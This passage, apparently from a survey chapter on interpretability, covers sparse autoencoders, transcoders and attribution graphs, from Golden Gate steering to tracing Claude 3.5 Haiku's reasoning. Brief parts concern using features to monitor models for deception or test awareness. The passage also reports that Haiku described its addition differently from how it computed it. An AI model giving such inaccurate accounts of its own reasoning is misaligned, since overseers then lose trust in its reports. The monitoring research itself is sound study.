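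*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses colored shapes to illustrate a more serious side effect, which is that an SAE may combine features the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" in perpendicular directions, and an input contains both with a strength of 1. With two separate entries, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single entry for "blue square", pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training a TopK SAE similarly favors the combined entry, because it uses one of the k places instead of two. A large enough dictionary may therefore contain nine colored shapes instead of three colors and three shapes.

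### From 512 neurons to millions of entries

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

One of its entries responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens that activate the entry and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a study of single neurons would have missed the feature. Setting the entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is useful evidence because the SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effect on the output.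 In a second model, trained from a different random start, the group found an entry whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first.

To find out whether this was typical, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged examples from the whole range of activations, which avoids the weakness of labels based on top images. The group considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented.

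Even so, Arabic script and its entry did not match one to one. The entry was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different Arabic entry was active.

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently proposed the same remedy for polysemantic neurons in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), first circulated in 2023. Bricken and colleagues cited research on deeper models as a sign that the method would work beyond one layer. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to their commercial models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of Claude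 3 Sonnet.

On average, fewer than 300 of Templeton and colleagues' dictionary entries were active per token. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of entries in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were never active, which left about 12 million live entries in the largest. The live entries mostly did not duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

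### The Golden Gate Bridge

One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In each of several languages, it was the most active entry on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. It also responded to photographs, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 of the entry's activations fitted its label, and it rated the strong ones as an almost perfect fit. Some weaker activations were for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

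Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when answering questions.

This experiment, called steering, shows that the later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits its label. The researchers wrote the label from texts that activated the entry and tested it on prompts that did not, so the result could have contradicted the label. But like other stimulation experiments, this one does not show whether Sonnet needs the direction to recognize the bridge, whether another direction would have the same effect, or what the direction does at ordinary strength, since the model would never produce an activation ten times its usual maximum by itself.

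Removing a feature that is active at its normal strength gives more evidence about what it usually does. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and removed each active feature in turn. The two features that contributed most to Sonnet predicting "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

They also tested their labels by looking for counterexamples. An entry that responded to a misspelled variable in Python code might have been detecting any misspelling, or only errors in Python. But it responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, and did not respond to a misspelling in English prose. The researchers concluded that it represented a broad range of programming errors. Increasing its activation made the model produce a false error message for correct code.

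The function assigned to the Golden Gate entry is narrower than the one assigned to zymase or even to the sentiment neuron, because recognizing one bridge is a tiny share of what a language model does. An ability divided among millions of such entries looks more like complex localization than direct localization. But a dictionary, like the object detectors in scene networks, supplies the parts without the steps that connect them. Researchers later tried to find those steps with transcoders, related tools that approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

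Whether the Golden Gate Bridge has its own feature also depends on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for popular tourist attractions in their smallest dictionary that responds to the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

### Splitting and missing features

As dictionaries grow, broad features tend to divide into narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The smallest dictionary trained on Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

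Splitting can reveal real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and the next larger one had three. One responded mainly to digits, one to letters, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary readable text. The digit entry made the model less likely to predict a digit next than the letter entry did. The researchers were puzzled at first, then traced this to how text is split into tokens. Adjacent digits usually form a single token, so the token after a lone digit is unlikely to start with another digit.

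They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. On this view, feature splitting is harmless because small and large dictionaries describe the same features at different levels of detail.

Leask and colleagues tested this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. They compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that reduces the reconstruction error adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increases the error duplicates information already there. Entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary mostly reduced the error, while closer matches mostly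 increased it. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarse.

To test whether entries were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second SAE often broke these directions into recognizable pieces. The direction for Einstein, for example, was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Some entries in large dictionaries also closely matched several entries in a smaller one, which fits the "blue square" effect better than the idea that large dictionaries only make finer distinctions.

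This is stronger evidence against completeness than against atomic features. The second SAE is trained to write directions as sparse sums, so its success in doing so does not show that the model builds them that way. But the result does weaken the case that a bigger dictionary will settle the matter. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

A complete dictionary may also be impractical. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it occurred in the data. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, and that finding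 them all with their methods would take more computing power than it took to train Sonnet.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified a fault that is harder to dismiss as a difference in detail. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that start with L and another for the word "lemon". Both should be active on "lemon", but the SAE can save an activation by building "starts with L" into the direction for "lemon" and leaving the general entry inactive. The general entry then works for most words that start with L but misses exceptions that nobody would guess from its label.

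Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found the few entries that best predicted a word's first letter, then looked for words where other entries carried that information instead. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Researchers had been trying to increase both size and sparsity.

This is a worse problem than splitting for anyone who wants to monitor a model. An entry labeled "deception" could respond correctly to every example a researcher checks and still fail to respond to a kind of deception that has its own entry.

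Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how common the problem is in recent designs by training several SAEs on GPT-2 small with the same data and number of directions. In the best of three standard designs, the main entries for a letter failed to activate and another activated instead in 21.4% of cases. Their own design, which replaces single directions with groups of six, reduced this to 8.7%. They argue that some features, such as the months of the year, fill several dimensions, so a single direction can capture only part of such a feature. However, the new design reconstructed activations slightly less well, and written explanations were less accurate for predicting when a group would be active (83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the standard designs).

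Absorption is a property of the SAE rather than the language model, so it doesn't support the retracing reading. It superficially resembles an integrated system because what the "L" entry does depends on which other entries exist, but this dependence arises while the SAE is training. The language model is the same whether or not the SAE's dictionary has an entry for lemons.

### Different starts, different dictionaries

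Training an SAE starts from random weights. If the entries correspond to parts of the model, training from different random weights should produce the same entries.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared only if its entries were similar in both the weights that detect the feature and the direction that represents it. The SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 entries on Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of 131,072 entries on Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their entries.

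Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a list of the features a model truly uses.

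Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the entries that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry of one dictionary had a close match in the others. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if in at most 5%. On average, an entry reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

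Agreement depended heavily on the type of SAE. The table compares designs that used a similar number of entries at a time.

| Type of SAE | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a charge on activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several levels of sparsity at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
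| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design gave by far the most repeatable dictionary but the least accurate reconstruction. More training helped only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cautions that an SAE can function well without finding reproducible features.

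Removing stable entries also changed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower activity. Explanations of unstable entries mentioned parts of words in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable entries. Stable entries more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

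Although the unstable entries changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in many different directions, and SAEs found nearly all of them every time. Another 20 lay in a single plane, and their directions reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the plane reliably, but the directions they learned within it varied between runs.

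So dictionaries disagree partly because they divide the same space differently. These entries fail as parts if a part has to be a single direction, but something reproducible remains if a part can be a plane or a larger subspace. Using subspaces would change the unit of analysis yet again, and researchers would still have to find out what each subspace does.

Other researchers have tried to make the entries more repeatable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues collected entries from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from these. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and did comparably well on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. This shows that stability need not reduce accuracy, although the method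 requires training several dictionaries to produce one.

### Random networks

A convincing feature label could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words, so an SAE trained on those activations can find a feature for the word "file" although the network has learned nothing about files.

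Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their model. The resulting dictionary contained many entries for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues report a more worrying 2025 result from Heap and others, in which SAEs trained on random transformers still received plausible automatic explanations. When Gerasimov's group ran the comparison with a random GPT-2, explanations of its dictionary entries could also score highly, but almost none of the entries were stable, whereas a large share were stable in the trained model.

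High scores for automatic explanations are therefore weak evidence that a part belongs to the model. Checking whether the part reappears across runs distinguishes trained from random networks much better. Neither test shows that the model uses the part, and showing that again requires an intervention.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, and its features don't describe the part it misses. The SAEs trained on Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

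Variance is a poor guide to importance, so researchers also feed the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. In Bricken and colleagues' model, using the 4,096-entry dictionary did 21% as much damage as deleting the layer of neurons. A dictionary with 131,072 entries and the same penalty on activation did 5.5% as much. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when run on the reconstruction from a 16-million-entry dictionary, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

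Scores of this kind can make a reconstruction seem better than it is. Dalili and Mahdavi's standard SAEs preserved at least 99.6% of GPT-2's predictive ability, on a scale where zero is the model's performance with the activations deleted. But these SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, and deleting that removes everything the earlier blocks have computed, so almost any reasonable approximation would score far above zero. By contrast, performance equivalent to a tenth of GPT-4's training compute is that of a noticeably weaker model.

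Some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct must be features that have no entry in its dictionary, since Leask and colleagues reduced the error of small dictionaries by adding entries from larger ones. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) also cites earlier research that found structure in what SAEs fail to reconstruct. An explanation that uses only dictionary entries may therefore omit something the model depends on.

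### Whether entries act separately

Ma and colleagues' own experiment comes close to the measure Wimsatt wanted, because it measures how much of a model's behavior a researcher can predict by treating the parts as independent. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active entries at one position. They removed several hundred random combinations of these entries, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and recorded the effect on a behavior such as choosing the right form of a verb. They then fitted a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each entry.

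For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the formula typically missed only 2.2% of the variation. It missed 12.0% when the researchers replaced the SAE's entries with random mixtures that covered the same space. The SAE's entries did better than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. The comparison resembles Bau and colleagues' rotation test of neurons, but it supports a stronger claim because it measures what happens when researchers remove the entries.

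The entries still interacted. Allowing for interactions between pairs improved the predicted ranking of combinations in all 18 cases, though the average correlation with the true ranking rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. The interactions mattered far more when Ma and colleagues steered a model with several entries at once on difficult exam questions. Adding up the entries' separate effects gave a correlation of 0.587, and including pairwise interactions raised it to 0.779.

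Its active entries are fairly close to separable parts within the range of activations the model normally produces, at least for these simple behaviors. The approximation gets much worse when steering takes the model outside that range, which was also a weakness of the pentagon.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a practical test of SAEs. The team compared how well detectors built from SAE entries and linear probes could detect harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. A linear probe is a single direction that researchers fit to labeled examples, and it needs no dictionary. The probes did better, and training SAEs specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, though it did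 not consider SAEs useless.

This result is evidence against dictionaries but not against directions, because the winning method also used a direction. A model may represent harmful intent in a readable way even if no small set of SAE entries matches it. The result fits easily with the new-parts reading, since it suggests that the researchers had chosen the wrong directions.

Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in their own comparison. They built directions from the same few examples they had used to find their SAE entries. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The two results are compatible because DeepMind's probes had an adequate set of labeled examples to learn from. With only a few examples, a ready-made dictionary has an advantage because the hardest part of the search is already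 done.

Much of the later defense of SAEs follows this line of argument. Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), argued in 2025 that people should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Some of the same researchers had already used SAEs to generate hypotheses. Someone who knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe, but that doesn't help someone who does not yet know what is wrong with a model.

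In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe how the company typically uses SAEs. Researchers find conversations in which a model behaves in worrying ways, look at which features were active, and sometimes find a more general tendency, such as signs of distress or an awareness of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other conversations. The drawback is that every token has its own list of active features, so even a short conversation can produce thousands, many of which concern grammar or word choice.

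Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged SAE's features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's features. Der and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Which SAE is more useful depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the model wrote or what kind of thing it was doing.

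## Attribution graphs of single answers

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues took a first step from cataloging features to explaining how features produce an answer. They estimated how much each SAE feature affected a behavior, such as subject-verb agreement, and kept the most influential features and connections as a circuit.

SAE features are awkward for this purpose. An SAE describes the activations at one point, which the next layer of neurons transforms. How strongly a feature before that layer affects a feature after it depends on which neurons are active, which in turn depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky and colleagues addressed this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder is much like an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Researchers can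 then calculate the direct connection between features in two transcoders as a weight that is the same for every input.

Researchers changed parts again, from SAEs to transcoders, this time because they wanted parts whose interactions they could calculate. Biochemists had found something similar in molecular groups.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned transcoders into a method for tracing a single answer. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the transcoder computes

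a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ lists the activations of the features at layer 3, and ŷ₃ approximates the output of the layer's neurons. E is the encoder matrix, and the D matrices are the decoders. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training jointly minimizes the squared error at all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

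The connections across layers avoid duplication. Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer would each need their own copy of the feature.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

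Next, the researchers replace the output of every layer of neurons with the transcoder's output, which gives them a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's error back at each layer and position. They also copy the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. Attention patterns are each head's weights on the positions it draws from, and normalization factors are the numbers by which the model divides its activations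 to keep them at a steady scale. These corrections guarantee that the adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

With attention and normalization fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = a_s × w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature and w_{s→t} is the effective weight from the source to the target, summed over all direct paths. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1. A Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.2, and a correction for the transcoder's errors contributes −0.3. The total of 2.9 is above the threshold, so the "Austin" feature is active.

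An *attribution graph* shows these influences as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. No arrows lead into an error node, so a researcher cannot trace an influence back past one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. The researchers make all influences positive and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to one. If the matrix A holds these values, the total influence of each node on every other is

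B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine nodes in ten. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while other settings left 27 or 236.

The researchers then grouped related features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but the researchers treated them as one unit because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. They also tried automatic grouping methods, but none worked for every case.

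The steps so far describe the replacement model, so the last step is to change the features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. The direct effects are almost certain to match, because the arrows already measure the direct effect of one feature on the next and the researchers also hold attention fixed during most of these experiments. The test is therefore weaker than it sounds, and mainly checks whether the effects carry on through later steps to the answer.

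### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its first example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin" (98% probability). The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have associated Dallas with Austin.

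In the graph, features for Dallas activated a group of features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, these two groups raised the probability of "Austin", partly through features that promote that word in particular. The Dallas features also connected directly to the features for saying "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited groups of features in Haiku itself. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital.

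A more demanding test was to replace Texas with another place. The researchers found the California features with a prompt about the state containing Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. They repeated this with four other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
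|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence that the model first represents the state and then uses that representation to find the capital. The prompt still mentioned Dallas and never mentioned Oakland, so a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". The last three replacements had to be much stronger, perhaps because the prompt is about a state and none of those places is a U.S. state.

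The experiment does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers set the Texas features to negative values that Haiku would not produce on its own. A large enough change could override a shortcut that matters in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative values because setting features to zero changed the output too little. They suspected that their features captured only part of each mechanism.

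Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later repeated the analysis on smaller public models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, also used Texas features to reach "Austin" and had a shortcut from Dallas. Arora and colleagues had found the intermediate step for this kind of question in small groups of neurons. The step is unlikely to be a quirk of one transcoder, since it appears in another model and in a description that uses no transcoder.

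### Parallel paths in addition

Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. One path in its graph adds the rough sizes of the numbers and gets about 92. Another adds the last digits and gets a sum ending in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Later features combine the two results, and 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

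Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the paths were separate. When they inhibited the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened while the path for rough size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. These results are better evidence that the two paths are partly independent than that they do the exact arithmetic their labels describe.

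Some of the features in between act like entries in an addition table. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A step like this is necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature, like an ordinary neuron, can only add up a contribution from each number and compare the total with a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both of the first two, it must therefore also be active for at least one of the others, whose sums are 4 and 6.

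The limit explains why there is an intermediate step but not why that step is a table. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Transcoder graphs of the same task contain many separate table entries instead of the helix. The replication group suspects that transcoders break up such shapes because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

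The entry for 6 and 9 seems to do the same job in very different texts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. That volume is from 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This meets Ylikoski's condition for a shared part more clearly than the attention heads with several jobs did.

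### How much a graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they thought even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, for instance, they found features for a possible final word before the line began in only about half of the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned a final word in the other poems or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

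To measure what a graph leaves out, researchers can trace all the influence on the answer back to where it starts. The *replacement score* is the share that starts in the prompt's tokens rather than in error nodes. For one graph of the 18-layer model completing a sentence with "telephone", the score was 0.61, so the other 39% started in error nodes. A more lenient measure, the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, was 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the two measures for the same prompt.

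Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

They also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the graph was 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same change to the original model and the adjusted replacement model. The effects on the two models were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but diverged considerably over subsequent layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for showing how features affect each other over the next few layers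 than for showing how the model gets from prompt to answer.

### Steps that a transcoder can skip

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the usual training method encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps.

The researchers built a two-layer network by hand so that they would know how it worked. It took four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and tested whether a differed from b and c also differed from d. The first layer had four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer had one neuron, which added up these four results, subtracted 1 and applied a ReLU, so it was active only when both conditions held.

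A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and supplied the second layer's output directly. A graph from this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with no step at the second layer. But the real network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Separate transcoders for each layer did find the second step.

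The penalty on active features causes this. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which grows more slowly than the number of layers the feature writes to. A feature that writes with a strength of 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four features that each write to one layer with the same strength have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, having it also write what later features would otherwise write adds little to the penalty.

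Nobody knows the true circuit in language models, so the researchers could only look for signs of the same effect. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B built with a cross-layer transcoder, almost all of the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers. In graphs built with separate transcoders, the layers contributed about equally.

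The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT License, a standard software license. Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. They were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 prompts without them, and inhibiting them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the text.

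The paper acknowledges that the cross-layer transcoder could describe Gemma correctly and that the extra step could be an artifact of the others. The steering results make this less likely, since the verb features also had a sensible effect on an invented license. In replies to the online version, one reader objected that the license example might show only that one dictionary lacked one feature. Another had tried applying a separate penalty to each layer, the fix the researchers considered most promising, and saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

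This bias casts some doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, because a transcoder that skips steps would produce a direct connection. The Texas step is less doubtful because it appeared despite the bias. Separate transcoders could help test the shortcut, and the first version of the replication group's public software used only those. If graphs made with them also show the shortcut, connections across layers are a less likely cause.

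### Features near the cutoff

An attribution graph includes only the features that were active on the original prompt, but an intervention can also activate others. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters in graphs between SAEs at neighboring layers of small Pythia models. Most were TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features.

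Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change. Li measured prediction error as a share of the actual change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. In the main pair, the typical error of a standard graph was 0.739. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's score, including inactive features, and chose the top features again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

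The corrected graph predicted features better than the standard graph, but it predicted the model's behavior worse. In a test of subject-verb agreement, its average error for the output was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. This happens because the SAE's description changes abruptly when one feature narrowly displaces another, even though the model's activations have barely moved. The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of the jump.

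Much of the switching therefore comes from the rule for choosing features, not from the language model. With ReLU SAEs, which do not fix the number of active features, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Features in a TopK dictionary can displace one another simply because a limited number can be active at once, so displacement alone does not show the mutual dependence of an integrated system. Li did not test cross-layer transcoders. Their JumpReLU features also jump from zero when they pass a threshold, but they do not compete to be active.

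### Tracing attention

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they do not explain why a head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show the more interesting part, which researchers already knew from studying induction heads: the heads attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

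Attention also affects how strongly features influence one another. If a head takes 60% of its information from the word "Dallas", a Dallas feature has six times as much influence through that head as it would at 10%. A feature that redirects the head therefore changes how strongly two other features are connected. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The features for "opposite" seemed to work by changing where heads attended, so their most important effect was missing from the graph.

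Tracing these effects is difficult because they depend on pairs of features. A head computes how much to attend to an earlier position by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from the earlier one, and every feature in the query can interact with every feature in the key. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs for each head and pair of positions.

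*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of such pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small sets of directions that queries and keys use to represent something specific, such as a category of words. It then calculates how much each set contributes to the attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. Anthropic researchers have also returned to studying the heads themselves. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, much like the displays researchers use to interpret features.

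### What belongs to the model

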